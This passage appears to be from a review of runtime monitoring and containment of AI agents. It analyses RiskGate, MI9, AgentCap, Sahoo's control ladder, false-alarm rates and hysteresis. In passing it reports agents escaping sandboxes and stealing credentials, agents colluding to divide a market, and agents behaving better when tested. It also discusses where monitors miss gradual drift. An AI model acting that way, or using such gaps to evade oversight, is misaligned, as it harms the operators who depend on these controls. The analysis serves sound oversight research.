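RiskGate, which Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe, is one of the more complete designs of this kind. Its principle is to allow an action only if the evidence that the agent is behaving normally exceeds an estimate of the risk that the monitor can't see, by a safety margin. That hidden risk has three parts: drift in behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and danger that appears only in a sequence of actions. In practice, the software works roughly as follows:

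1. It learns what is normal by counting transaction outcomes and tool calls for each type of activity and customer. Where it has little data on one type, it leans on the overall record.
2. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the last 300 transaction outcomes and, separately, of the last 200 tool calls.
3. To set each threshold, it draws 5,000 imaginary windows from the normal proportions and takes the value that only 0.5 per cent of them exceed. With two thresholds, the chance of a false alarm at any one check is at most about 1 per cent.
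4. It compares how often it blocks each group of customers with how often it blocks everyone else.
5. It searches the agent's whole plan for known patterns of fraud.
6. Any of the blocking checks can stop the action, and no later check can reverse the block.

Marín and Chaudhary set three conditions for adequate governance: continuous monitoring, anticipation of a breach before it happens, and interventions that can only tighten the limits. They argue that the last condition prevents an attacker from manipulating the system into raising its thresholds. It also means that the software can't loosen limits that are too strict, so a person has to.

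A separate learning routine chooses among drift thresholds and can loosen them over time. It loses two points for a false alarm and one for a missed anomaly, which pushes it towards looser thresholds. This conflicts with the design's stated aim of accepting false alarms to avoid misses.

Nobody has yet measured how often RiskGate catches real misconduct or raises false alarms. The paper rates its coverage of eleven documented failures of AI agents as high for two, partial for eight and low for one, and applies the equations to two invented cases. In the first, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just under the $5,000 at which a second person must approve. The divergence reaches about 0.002 bits, well below the threshold of 0.085. The invoice agent's busy quarter, at 0.13 bits, would have crossed that threshold.

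The search for fraud patterns blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has gone. Under the stated rule, however, three such transfers are enough to form the pattern. This is a fair argument for checking sequences as well as proportions, but weaker evidence that the system would catch a fraud whose pattern nobody had written down.

### Rath's study of agent drift

A monitor that needs hundreds of actions to establish what is normal may be too slow if agents drift quickly. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which other work cites for the speed of drift, modelled 847 workflows in which several agents cooperate on business automation, financial analysis or compliance. The first 20 interactions of each workflow served as its baseline. A stability index combined twelve measurements, including the wording of outputs, the order of tool calls, agreement between agents and how often people had to intervene.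 Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Drifted systems succeeded on 50.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 87.3 per cent for stable ones.

All 847 workflows were simulated, so the figures depend on Rath's assumptions about how agents behave and can't establish that real agents deteriorate at this rate or at all.

Another problem is that the index counts human interventions as a sign of drift, and the paper then reports more of them as a consequence of drift. The cut-off also varies. The definition of drift uses an index below 0.75 for three windows in a row, the median of 73 uses a single value of 0.85, and the comparison of success rates uses 0.70. Each window covers 50 interactions, and a quarter of the cases crossed the cut-off by interaction 52, just after the first full window. The early onset may therefore partly result from the measuring method.

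Papers that cite the result have tended to omit these limits. Kaptein and colleagues write that Rath demonstrated measurable degradation. Marín and Chaudhary do mention the simulation, but they use its median of 73 to support their claim that unsupervised agents cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations. Designers who set their monitoring windows by this figure would be relying on a model that nobody has checked against working agents.

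### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions and 10 of them diverge. Its monitor detects 95 per cent of diverging sessions and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others.

| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Truly diverging | 10 | 9.5 |
| Normal | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 |

Only about 9 per cent of the alarms are correct, because normal sessions outnumber diverging ones by a thousand to one. Detecting every diverging session would barely raise that share. To raise it to 90 per cent, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from about 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

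The share of sessions with a false alarm also depends on how often the monitor checks. If it made 20 independent checks per session, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 18 per cent of normal sessions would have at least one. RiskGate's 1 per cent limit applies to a single check, so it does not guarantee the same limit for a whole session.

Real monitors can do much worse. *DART* (2026) compares an AI judge with human raters on 200 cases. It defines "drift" as harmful content that training had added to a model's answers. The judge found 82 of the 102 drift cases and wrongly flagged 15 of the other 98. So 85 per cent of its alarms were correct, but only because about half the cases were drift. At the same error rates, the judge would raise 8 correct alarms and about 1,500 false ones in the company's 10,000 sessions.

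The alarm is still useful. In the first example, a session that sets it off is 87 times as likely to be diverging as one picked at random, and staff could review 109 sessions. But the company can't sensibly treat each alarm as proof of divergence.

An automatic response is worth having if the harm it prevents in the 9.5 correct cases exceeds the harm it causes in the 99.9 false ones, so a correct stop must prevent at least 10.5 times as much harm as a false stop causes. Saving a full record of the session easily meets this test. Holding a large payment for ten minutes for review probably does too, because a late payment is easy to put right and a stolen one may not be. Cancelling the agent's access and leaving a hundred suppliers unpaid probably fails, unless a single missed case could be catastrophic.

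*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) applies the same logic to monitors that interrupt a model's step-by-step reasoning. Interruptions often spoil correct reasoning by one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, so 56 to 59 per cent of the monitor's alarms must be right before it does more good than harm. In another case, a monitor could still help even if more than 70 per cent of its alarms were wrong.

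*Recursive Governance* (2026) builds the distinction into its thresholds. A reading of up to one and a half times the threshold puts an agent under review, and only a higher reading can take it offline. In simulation, this method separated all the normal agents from those with artificially added drift, but it will probably separate real agents less cleanly.

A second monitor can greatly reduce false alarms if its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's. Running the 109 flagged sessions through such a monitor, with the same error rates, would leave 9 correct alarms and 1 false one. But two AI monitors that read the same transcript are likely to be misled by the same things.

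A definite event is a better trigger for severe automatic responses than a statistical score. When an agent reaches the internet from a sandbox that is supposed to have no connection, as OpenAI's agents did, a false alarm is unlikely. A change in how often an agent uses each tool has many innocent explanations, so it is better used to trigger closer monitoring or a short hold.

### Combining several measurements

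Most designs take several measurements and must combine them before they can respond. The method of combining them affects which agents are stopped. Suppose two agents each have three scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better and anything below 0.4 is unacceptable.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.45 |
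| Separate limits of 0.4 | One breached | None breached |

The average makes A look healthier than B because two good scores offset a serious failure. The same thing happens in RiskGate's second invented case, in which a credit agent gradually comes to block one group of applicants more than others. By the 500th application the gap has passed its limit, yet the weighted index is still well above zero, at 0.634. The forecast is wrong too. At application 300, the index is on course to reach zero after about 1,219 more applications, but the gap will pass its limit after only 181. Marín and Chaudhary call this error conservative, but a forecast that puts the breach too late is dangerous. They also keep a separate limit for each measurement, and the fairness limit would catch the breach.

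The minimum shows A's failure but not how many scores are low, since an agent with three scores of 0.10 would get the same result as A. It also gives the noisiest measurement the most influence. Separate limits preserve the most information, because staff can see which one the agent has breached, but they miss B, whose scores are all poor without any being unacceptable. False alarms also accumulate, so twelve independent limits, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm about 11 per cent of the time.

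Kaptein and colleagues combine their policy scores into the probability that an action breaks at least one policy. If twenty policies each give a 5 per cent chance of a violation, the combined probability is 64 per cent, enough to block an action that no single policy would stop. This calculation is correct if the scores are independent probabilities. In their software, however, the scores are severity ratings, which nobody has checked against actual violations.

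Separate limits are the safest choice for dangers that must not be traded against each other. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue that low risk elsewhere should never offset an agent's access to payments or its power to take irreversible actions. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) likewise scores robots on seven separate dimensions, including unauthorised actions, recovery from failure and response to human override, because a robot can finish its task while breaking the rules. A single figure such as Sahoo's Control Quality Score is still useful to a commander with little time, and an average can reveal a general decline that separate limits miss, but neither should cancel a breach of a separate limit.

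### Whether the scores predict real incidents

No study from 2026 appears to have tested whether a divergence score predicts real incidents with AI agents. The available results come from easier tests. The detector in *Nautilus Compass* (2026) ranked a deviant prompt above a normal one 92 per cent of the time, but its developers wrote the 100 test prompts by hand and warn that real prompts may differ. In a simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, comparing behaviour with what was expected gave a median of 65 steps' warning before a violation, while counting prohibited actions gave 12. They designed the simulation so that harmless behaviour shifted before prohibited actions began, and an agent that went straight to a prohibited action would give no such warning.

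The closest thing to a real test is OpenAI's retrospective check of its new monitoring against the Hugging Face attack. It covers a single incident and does not show how many false alarms the same settings would raise in an ordinary week. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports an earlier case, from March 2023, in which developers using GPT-4 noticed that its behaviour had changed without any announced update. The change came to light through posts on a developer forum about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had gone off.

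A proper test would need records of agents' work in which people had marked the real violations. Kaptein and colleagues say that these don't yet exist on the scale required, and that people would first have to agree on what counts as a violation. Serious incidents are also rare, which makes any estimate imprecise. A monitor that caught all ten incidents in a company's records could still miss a quarter of future ones, within the usual 95 per cent margin of error.

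Automatic responses make the evidence harder to collect, because once software has stopped a session, nobody can observe what the agent would have done. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in a mode that records its scores without acting on them. Before any agent loses its tools, the company learns how often the policy would have been wrong, but it has to rely on other safeguards during the trial.

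## Thresholds, steps and the return to normal

A company that trusts its measurement still has to decide where to put each threshold, what crossing it should trigger and when the restriction should end. The drone mission at the river crossing is a useful example because Sahoo gives enough figures to recalculate most of it. The scenario is invented, so the figures can show whether the rules are consistent with each other but not whether they would work.

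### The Control Quality Score

Sahoo combines six measurements, each running from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). The score is the lowest of the six.

| Measurement | What it compares | Start | 23 min | 28 min | 33 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The drones' understanding of orders with what the commander meant | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Correction | How far a drone changes course when corrected with how far it should | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
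| Belief | The drones' confidence in key assessments with the commander's | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Allowance | Irreversible actions taken with the budget for them | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Freshness | Time since the last confirmed status report with a maximum | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Coherence | Drones that respond and follow orders with the whole formation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
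| **Score** | | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** |

The false sensor data arrive at minute 23, one drone largely ignores the commander's correction at minute 28, and the commander resets its beliefs at minute 33. By minute 45 the score is back to 0.86. Each range of the score has its own response:

| Score | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | More status reports and more test commands |
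| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Reversible actions only, and no further use of the allowance |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Hold position, with authorisation for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down |

### Checking the arithmetic

At minute 28 the drone makes only 40 per cent of the change the commander wanted, but its correction measurement is 0.67. The formula divides the result by a target, so the target must be 0.6. At the start and at minute 33, the measurement equals the undivided result (0.92 and 0.88), so the target must be 1. With a target of 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would be 0.40, on the boundary of the level where the drones need permission for every action. Sahoo may have meant the target to vary with the size of the correction, but the paper's pass marks are 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones, and neither produces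 the measurements at the start and at minute 33. Whoever chooses the target can therefore move the drones to the boundary of a stricter level without any change in their behaviour.

The paper also claims that the score reflected the compound effect of two measurements getting worse together. But the score is a minimum, so it reflects only the lower measurement, which here is the belief measurement of 0.58. The score would have been the same if the drone had held the same beliefs but obeyed the correction perfectly.

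The return to normal has a bigger problem, because the allowance measurement depends on the total of all irreversible actions so far, which can't go down. If each drone has a budget of 5 units, as in the scenario, a reading of 0.71 means that 1.45 units have been used. For the score to reach 0.86, the commander would have to write off 0.75 of those units or raise the budget to about 10.4. Sahoo lets commanders replenish budgets, but nobody does so in the scenario. Without replenishment, the score can't rise above 0.71, and the drones stay under elevated monitoring.

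*Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a design for protecting agents against attacks that use up their resources, warns against resetting an agent's ledgers and counters when the agent recovers, because the attacker could then use up its budget again.

The allowance also restricts drones that are doing nothing wrong. A drone is meant to be able to spend its whole budget before requesting more, but once it has spent more than 40 per cent, the score drops below 0.6 and the ladder freezes the rest. So the separate alert that Sahoo sets for an allowance below 0.3 would never go off.

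Two smaller errors support the same conclusion. At minute 28 coherence is still 1.00, but it should be 0.875 because one drone in eight is not following its orders. At minute 23 the dashboard alerts the commander to a belief measurement of 0.64, but the paper's alert for belief starts below 0.6. Both errors are easy to fix, and finding them in an invented scenario takes little effort. A designer who worked through a few missions on paper before building anything would probably find more.

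### A small chance of serious harm

Sahoo's ladder responds to how bad things are now. A regulator may instead want to respond to what might happen, and a small chance of disaster can matter more than a likely nuisance. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a trigger of this kind for harm that AI does to democracy. They rate severity, *S*, from 0 to 1, and a response starts when

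P(*S* ≥ *s*) ≥ α

Each response requires a probability of at least α that severity is at least *s*. The values of α and *s* differ by response and change gradually over a six-year introduction.

| Response | Initial *s* | Initial α | Final *s* | Final α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced monitoring | 0.2 | 10% | 0.3 | 15% |
| Regulatory review | 0.5 | 5% | 0.6 | 10% |
| Emergency response | 0.8 | 1% | 0.75 | 5% |

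Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of severity above 0.2, a 3 per cent chance of severity above 0.5 and a 2 per cent chance of severity above 0.8. With the initial values, the emergency response starts, because 2 per cent is above its 1 per cent threshold. The thresholds for monitoring and review are 10 and 5 per cent, so the regulator would start the emergency response without being instructed to do either.

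It is reasonable to act on a smaller probability when the harm is worse. But testing each response separately is a mistake, because a stronger response can then trigger without the milder ones. Making every response automatically include the milder ones would solve this problem.

The paper's explanation of the final values doesn't match its list. It says the severity thresholds fall as institutions mature, which makes the triggers more sensitive, while the required probabilities rise. But only the emergency threshold falls. The monitoring and review thresholds rise along with the required probabilities, so both responses become harder to trigger. In the example above, the emergency response would end two to three years into the introduction, when the required probability rose above the actual one, even if the danger hadn't changed.

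A deeper problem is that Sahoo and Chhawacharia calculate the probabilities from the severity of past incidents, which may reveal little about the system that a regulator is worried about. If the record held 500 incidents, all below 0.8, a new one with a severity of 0.95 would raise the share of incidents above 0.8 to only 0.2 per cent. The emergency response would not start until the sixth such incident.

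*The Last Vote* says that high scores from the formula should start deliberation, not mechanical responses. The five states in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026), from "Monitored" to "Critical", are likewise meant to support human oversight, not replace it. In *The Last Vote*, safety committees may also suspend a system that itself scores above 0.8 until they have completed a full review. This avoids the problem with the historical record, but the suspension has no time limit, so it could last a long time if the review is slow.

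### Hysteresis

A score that hovers around a threshold can switch a restriction on and off repeatedly. Suppose the invoice agent loses its payment tools when its score falls below 0.6, and its next six scores are 0.61, 0.59, 0.62, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.72.

| Score | One threshold at 0.6 | On below 0.6, off at 0.7 | On below 0.6, for at least three readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | Free | Free | Free |
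| 0.59 | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| 0.62 | Free | Restricted | Restricted |
| 0.58 | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| 0.64 | Free | Restricted | Free |
| 0.72 | Free | Free | Free |
| **Switches** | **4** | **2** | **2** |

With a single threshold, the agent loses its tools twice and gets them back twice, perhaps halfway through a batch of payments. The second rule uses hysteresis, which means that the thresholds for entering and leaving a restriction are different. The third sets a minimum duration. Both rules switch the restriction on or off only twice. Sahoo's ladder has single thresholds, so the same six scores would switch the drones' restrictions four times.

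Hysteresis reduces switching by keeping the agent restricted for longer, sometimes much longer. Suppose an agent's true score is steady at 0.65 and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the restriction applies whenever a reading is below 0.6, it switches on or off about 27 times in 100 readings and is on for 16 per cent of them. If it starts below 0.6 but ends only above 0.7, it switches about 16 times but is on for half of the readings. An agent whose normal score lies between the two thresholds can get stuck in whichever state it happens to enter. The designer should therefore find out what healthy agents usually score and set the exit threshold below that.

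### Testing for recovery

Engineers have long used circuit breakers, which stop requests to a failing computer service for a minimum time. *HiveMind* (2026), which schedules requests from many AI agents, stops sending requests when half of the last 20 have failed, then waits ten seconds and lets one through. If that request succeeds, normal service resumes, and if it fails, the wait starts again. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same method to decide which tools an agent should rely on, but returns a recovered tool to full use gradually, over several successful calls, so that a sudden rush doesn't overwhelm it.

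One successful request is decent evidence that a server has recovered, because a server doesn't behave better when tested, but an AI agent might. Even an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone can pass by luck. If it ignores half of all corrections at random, it will pass one test half the time, but five in a row only 3 per cent of the time. In the drone scenario, the restrictions loosen after the resistant drone responds well to one test command. Sahoo requires test commands to look exactly like routine ones, which makes it harder for the drone to behave well only when tested, but one test is still too few.

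### Restricting quickly and restoring slowly

Many designs restrict an agent after little evidence and require much more before they restore its authority. *AgentCap* (2026), a system that controls which tools an agent can use, gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8. Each anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, while each normal action raises it by only 1 per cent of its distance from 1. Three anomalies in a row lower the starting score to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent can no longer write data after the second anomaly and loses all its tools after the third.

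An agent would need to take 79 normal actions to recover from one anomaly and 129 to recover from three. But an agent with no tools can't take many normal actions, so a system like this needs to give it another way to recover, such as a trial with harmless tasks.

The imbalance also means that false alarms can greatly lower a blameless agent's score. If 1 per cent of its actions set off false alarms, its score will average about 0.77 in the long run. At 5 per cent the average is 0.39, low enough for the agent to lose write access. *AgentCap* tried 23 combinations of settings, and the number of anomalies it took for the agent to lose all its tools ranged from one to ten. There is little evidence to guide the choice of settings.

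AI agents behave somewhat similarly when they judge one another. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents played eleven games with a partner whose answers were sometimes wrong. They came to trust a partner with a clean record within a few games, but were slow to regain trust in one that began with a mistake. Two mistakes close together delayed recovery more than two far apart, even when the second of the separated mistakes was more recent. Anomalies close together also delay recovery more under *AgentCap*'s formula, because the score has no time to rise between them. The longer delay is sensible if a cluster means that something has gone badly wrong with the agent, but unfair if both anomalies had a single outside cause, such as a broken tool that the agent tried twice.

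*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule that restricts an agent's authority at once and restores it slowly. The rule combines trust, stability and risk into a score that sets one of six levels of authority. If the score falls by more than 0.1 between two readings, the agent drops immediately to the level for its new score. To rise one level, it needs three readings in a row at least 0.05 above the threshold. The paper compared this with a symmetric rule, which needs three readings in a row to move the agent in either direction.

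In each of 100 simulated runs, the agent's condition was poor or getting worse for 20 intervals. The table shows the average number of those intervals in which the agent had more authority than its score justified.

| Length of the decline | Rule that reacts to sudden drops | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

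The first rule responds well to a sudden decline but rarely to a gradual one. A total fall of about 0.31, spread over five intervals, is about 0.06 per interval, which rarely reaches the 0.1 drop that the rule requires. If no single drop is large enough, the agent keeps its level however low the score gets, because the rule has no other way to reduce authority. A company that compares an agent only with its behaviour the week before can miss a gradual decline for the same reason. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a threshold for the score itself, which should help, though they haven't tested it. Their simulation contained no real agent, and the six levels did not correspond to any actual permissions.

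They also found that two agents with the same score can have very different authority because of their histories. At a score of 0.536, for example, one agent was at level 0 and another at level 3. Under the rule as they describe it, if both scores stayed there, the first agent would reach level 2 after six readings and stop, because it needs 0.55 to go further. The second would stay at level 3 indefinitely. Hysteresis is meant to create some dependence on history, but it means that a company can't explain an agent's restrictions from its current score alone and has to keep a record of the agent's history.

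### Who can lift a restriction

Many designs let software tighten an agent's limits but require a person to loosen them. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), which turns tasks that an agent often repeats into fixed routines, allows a routine's autonomy to be reduced without authorisation but requires a human to approve each increase. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suspends an agent whose plan is too risky and keeps it suspended unless a higher authority responds. That authority is usually a person but can be another agent.

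There are good reasons to be more cautious about loosening limits than about tightening them. An improvement in the score is weaker evidence than a decline, because the limits themselves may have caused it. An invoice agent with no payment tools makes no suspicious payments, so its score improves even if it would steal at the next opportunity. Keeping the limits too long may delay payments, but late payments are easier to put right than stolen ones. Marín and Chaudhary argue that requiring a person to approve any loosening denies attackers an automatic way to bring it about.

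The drawback is that restrictions accumulate. The automatic controller in the RiskGate system shuts the agent down when it needs to tighten a threshold further and can't. If such a controller tightened a threshold by 10 per cent after each false alarm, ten false alarms would reduce the threshold to 35 per cent of its original value, and each reduction would lead to more false alarms. Unless an operator regularly loosens the thresholds, a system like this will tend to shut down agents that have done nothing wrong.

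Operators have limited time, though. The company with 10,000 agent sessions and 109 alarms would need about 18 hours of staff time to spend ten minutes on each alarm. With that workload, staff will probably start approving releases without reading them, and human approval then adds delay but little safety.

The rule for lifting a restriction should therefore depend on how severe the restriction is. Extra checks on an agent's payments can expire automatically after a fixed time and a run of good readings. If the agent has lost its payment tools, a person should find out what went wrong before restoring them. Repairing the known fault may not be enough, as OpenAI found when it restarted its tests in July 2026.

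The argument for tightening restrictions automatically is weaker where a restriction can do serious harm. If an agent orders medicines for a hospital, taking away its tools may be as dangerous as letting it keep them. It might be better in that case for the restriction to end after an hour unless a pharmacist renews it. The hospital would then need to have a pharmacist available, but it would need one anyway to order medicines while the agent couldn't.

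### Steps and sliding scales

A ladder may treat a score of 0.59 very differently from one of 0.61, although the difference may be noise. Such jumps can encourage people or agents to stay just above a threshold, much as banks avoid the capital levels that restrict their payouts. They can also encourage them to act before a restriction arrives, as traders may do when they expect a trading halt. A continuous response avoids these jumps because a small change in the score changes the limits only slightly.

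Suppose the invoice agent's payment limit is $10,000 multiplied by its score. Over the six scores in the hysteresis example, the limit moves between $5,800 and $7,200, and most payments are unaffected. But a supplier's $6,000 invoice is allowed at 0.61, blocked at 0.59, allowed at 0.62, blocked at 0.58 and then allowed again. The flickering comes back for anyone whose invoice is near the limit, because each payment is still either allowed or blocked even though the limit changes continuously.

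Continuous responses work better for things that vary by degree, such as how often an agent may act or how much of its work people check. A company could review 39 per cent of payments at a score of 0.61 and 41 per cent at 0.59, and no supplier would notice. Steps suit permissions that an agent either has or lacks, and they are easier for staff to learn and for auditors to check. *HiveMind* uses both, continuously adjusting its request rate and relying on the circuit breaker when failures are too frequent for that adjustment to be enough.

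### When a ladder is too slow

Gradual escalation gives people time to find and correct the cause of a failure, but harm can occur before the system is shut down. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents stole credentials two hours and forty minutes after the first alert. A response with three steps before shutdown, each allowing an hour for objections, would have stopped the agents twenty minutes after the theft. Allowing half an hour for each step would have stopped them more than an hour before it.

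A ladder that can skip steps may still respond slowly if its measurement is slow. Suppose RiskGate is monitoring the invoice agent's last 200 tool calls, a tenth of which are normally payments, and the agent suddenly starts making only payments. By the usual approximation, the divergence would cross RiskGate's threshold only at about the seventeenth payment in a row.

Forecasting can give some extra time to respond. Marín and Chaudhary fit a straight line to the last 50 values of their safety index and calculate when the index will reach zero. An index of 0.6 falling by 0.017 a second has about 35 seconds left, while one holding steady at 0.6 needs no response. This helps with a decline already under way, but not with a sudden failure.

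Sahoo's ladder responds weakly to a single disastrous act. Sending an authorisation to release a weapon counts as 1 unit, the maximum on its scale of irreversibility. With a budget of 5 units, this would lower the allowance measurement from 1 to 0.8, and the response to a score of 0.8 is more monitoring. In the drone scenario, three drones already treat the false target as real at minute 23, but the formation is under elevated monitoring and can still take irreversible actions. Over the next five minutes, the allowance falls from 0.88 to 0.71.

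In *Think Before You Act* (2026), agents check their own plans against rules before acting. An agent must stop and hand the decision to a person, with no gradual steps in between, if the action is prohibited outright, if it can't be undone, or if the agent can't tell whether it is allowed. This is the right approach for irreversible actions, though the check would be safer outside the agent's reach than in its own reasoning. Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible, which isn't always obvious. Sending an email looks harmless in a list of tools, but if customer records are attached, the disclosure can't be undone.

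## How the response is carried out, and what experiments found

If the invoice agent crosses a threshold after which it may make no more payments, the company can add that rule to the agent's instructions or cancel the agent's access to the bank. An instruction works only if the agent reads it, remembers it and gives it more weight than its other aims. Cancelling access works even if the agent forgets the rule or disagrees with it, because a language model only produces text. A separate program reads the agent's request, adds the company's credentials and sends it to the bank. If that program blocks the request, the agent can't pay anyone.

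*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out rules for AI agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. Johnson notes that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent penalized in one round may not know about the penalty in the next. Johnson therefore wants the system itself to enforce penalties by limiting access, while still letting agents and their operators look up their standing.

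Software can fine an agent by taking money from its account without its cooperation, but the fine changes what the agent does next only if the agent wants money and connects the loss with its conduct. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) sorts penalties for AI agents into three kinds: lower rewards, fewer capabilities (such as tools, shared memory or channels to other agents) and exclusion from the network. Taking away a capability limits the harm regardless of what the agent wants, while lowering a reward works only if the agent is pursuing what it loses.

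Imposed responses cover only the routes the software controls. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes through a package server that nobody had meant as an exit, and then stole credentials. Cancelling an agent's own permissions does little if it has someone else's password.

### MI9

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a set of controls for AI agents that they developed at the bank Barclays. It has four levels of containment:

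1. **Monitoring.** The agent keeps working while the software collects more data about it, and a person checks its high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention.** The agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until somebody has reviewed them.
3. **Tool restriction.** The software withdraws some kinds of tool and, where possible, offers a safer version, such as permission to read a database but not to change it.
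4. **Isolation.** The agent continues in a simulated environment, where its tools return realistic answers but have no effect outside.

Shutdown is a last resort, for critical violations that these levels fail to contain.

An agent in a higher risk tier also gets a stronger response to the same violation. To set the tier, staff score the agent from 0 to 3 on twelve abilities, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much the agent carries over between sessions). They divide the total by 36 to get an index from 0 to 1, with a new tier starting above 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. An invoice agent with 10 points would have an index of 0.28, which puts it in the second-lowest tier.

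The index measures how independently an agent works, not how much damage it can do, so an agent that can pay out $10 million may score the same as one with a limit of $100. Wang and colleagues cover potential damage in a separate rating of the context, which includes the money at risk and how hard a mistake is to reverse, but each organisation has to decide how to combine that rating with the tier. Their sample thresholds for an investment bank don't explain how to do this either. There may be good reasons for the different penalties in the sample, but the tiers can't explain why a trading agent in the top tier loses some tools if it touches a financial instrument without authorisation, while a customer-service agent two tiers lower goes into isolation for touching an account without authorisation.

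MI9 discusses the harm that stopping an agent can do at more length than most designs. A bank's trading agent might buy shares and then sell a related contract to protect the bank against a fall in the share price. If software stops the agent between the two steps, the bank holds the shares without that protection. Letting the agent finish its current task avoids this, but doesn't help when the task itself is the problem. For those cases, somebody must decide beforehand how to safely abandon each kind of task partway through, for instance by selling the shares.

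Isolation leaves a similar problem to fix afterwards. An invoice agent in a simulation may record forty payments that no supplier received, and staff would have to correct its records before returning it to work. The agent might also recognise the simulation and behave better there.

Delegation makes containment harder because an agent that has lost its payment tools could ask another agent to pay. MI9 records each permission that one agent passes to another, sets an expiry date on it, and can withdraw it all along the chain. If a subordinate agent breaks a rule, the software may also increase its monitoring of the agent that delegated the work. These measures all depend on a complete record, which OpenAI lacked when it tried to shut down a whole model family in July.

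The evidence for MI9 is weak because language models wrote the 1,033 test scenarios, generated the logs of how each monitoring system handled them, and scored the results. In these tests, MI9 detected 99.8 per cent of violations but blocked only 57.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 11.6 and 2 per cent for two combinations of existing tools. These figures reflect what a language model expects from such systems more than how well they would contain a real agent. Even if they are accurate, MI9 failed to block about four in ten attempts, and detecting an action such as a payment after it has happened does not reverse it.

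Wang and colleagues also claim that the part of MI9 that checks sequences of actions will never halt legitimate work by mistake, but one of their examples suggests it could. In that example, a bank transfer needs a manager's approval within 60 seconds. If the manager approves in time but the record of the approval reaches the monitor late, the software will treat the transfer as a violation.

### Blocking and rolling back

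Automatic responses can also apply to a new version of a model before or after its release. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes three gates at each stage of development: one for measured performance and safety, one for legal and procedural duties, and one for carbon and water use. A gate can pass a version, block it, or throttle it by limiting how much it may run.

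Catapang describes three cases, each pairing an automatic step with a human one. If a model treats language groups too differently, software blocks the release and opens a repair ticket with examples, and a reviewer may approve the model only after it is tested again and passes. If further training has made the model's answers more toxic, software blocks the new version and restores the last one that passed, and the safety lead signs off on the repair. If the projected emissions per query exceed a budget, software throttles or blocks the model and proposes a smaller one, and the platform's owner records the trade-offs and signs the release.

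The paper reports no empirical results, only a plan for getting them. One of its worked examples also contains an error. A chatbot recommends refunds to 65 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of another. A rule that flags differences greater than 0.1 would miss this, because the difference is exactly 0.1, but Catapang says the rule would catch it. The software gate would apply the rule literally and pass the case, though a human reviewer would probably look into it.

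Rolling back to an earlier version is attractive because users keep a working service. But it doesn't undo what the newer version did while it was live, so any payments it made are not reversed. If the model drifted gradually, the last version that passed may have drifted too. An agent's notes may also remain after the model is changed. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents went on colluding at close to the previous level after the experimenters stopped rewarding it. Wiping both agents' memories at the same point ended the collusion every time.

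### The Cournot experiment

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed tests so far of automatic penalties on AI agents. The test used Cournot competition, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make products A and B. One firm could make A more cheaply, and the other B.

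The experiment replicated an earlier one by Lin and colleagues from 2024, in which the price of each product was $100 minus half the total output. A unit cost $40 for the firm with the advantage and $50 for the other. With those numbers, a round works out like this:

| | Firms compete | Each makes only its cheaper product | Firms share both products and hold back output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per firm | 46.7 of the cheaper, 26.7 of the other | 60 of the cheaper | 30 of each |
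| Price | $63.33 | $70 | $70 |
| Profit per firm | $1,444 | $1,800 | $1,500 |

Dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round, while customers pay higher prices and get less. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and couldn't communicate directly. They saw prices, outputs, profits and market shares from up to 30 past rounds, and kept notes on their plans and their competitor.

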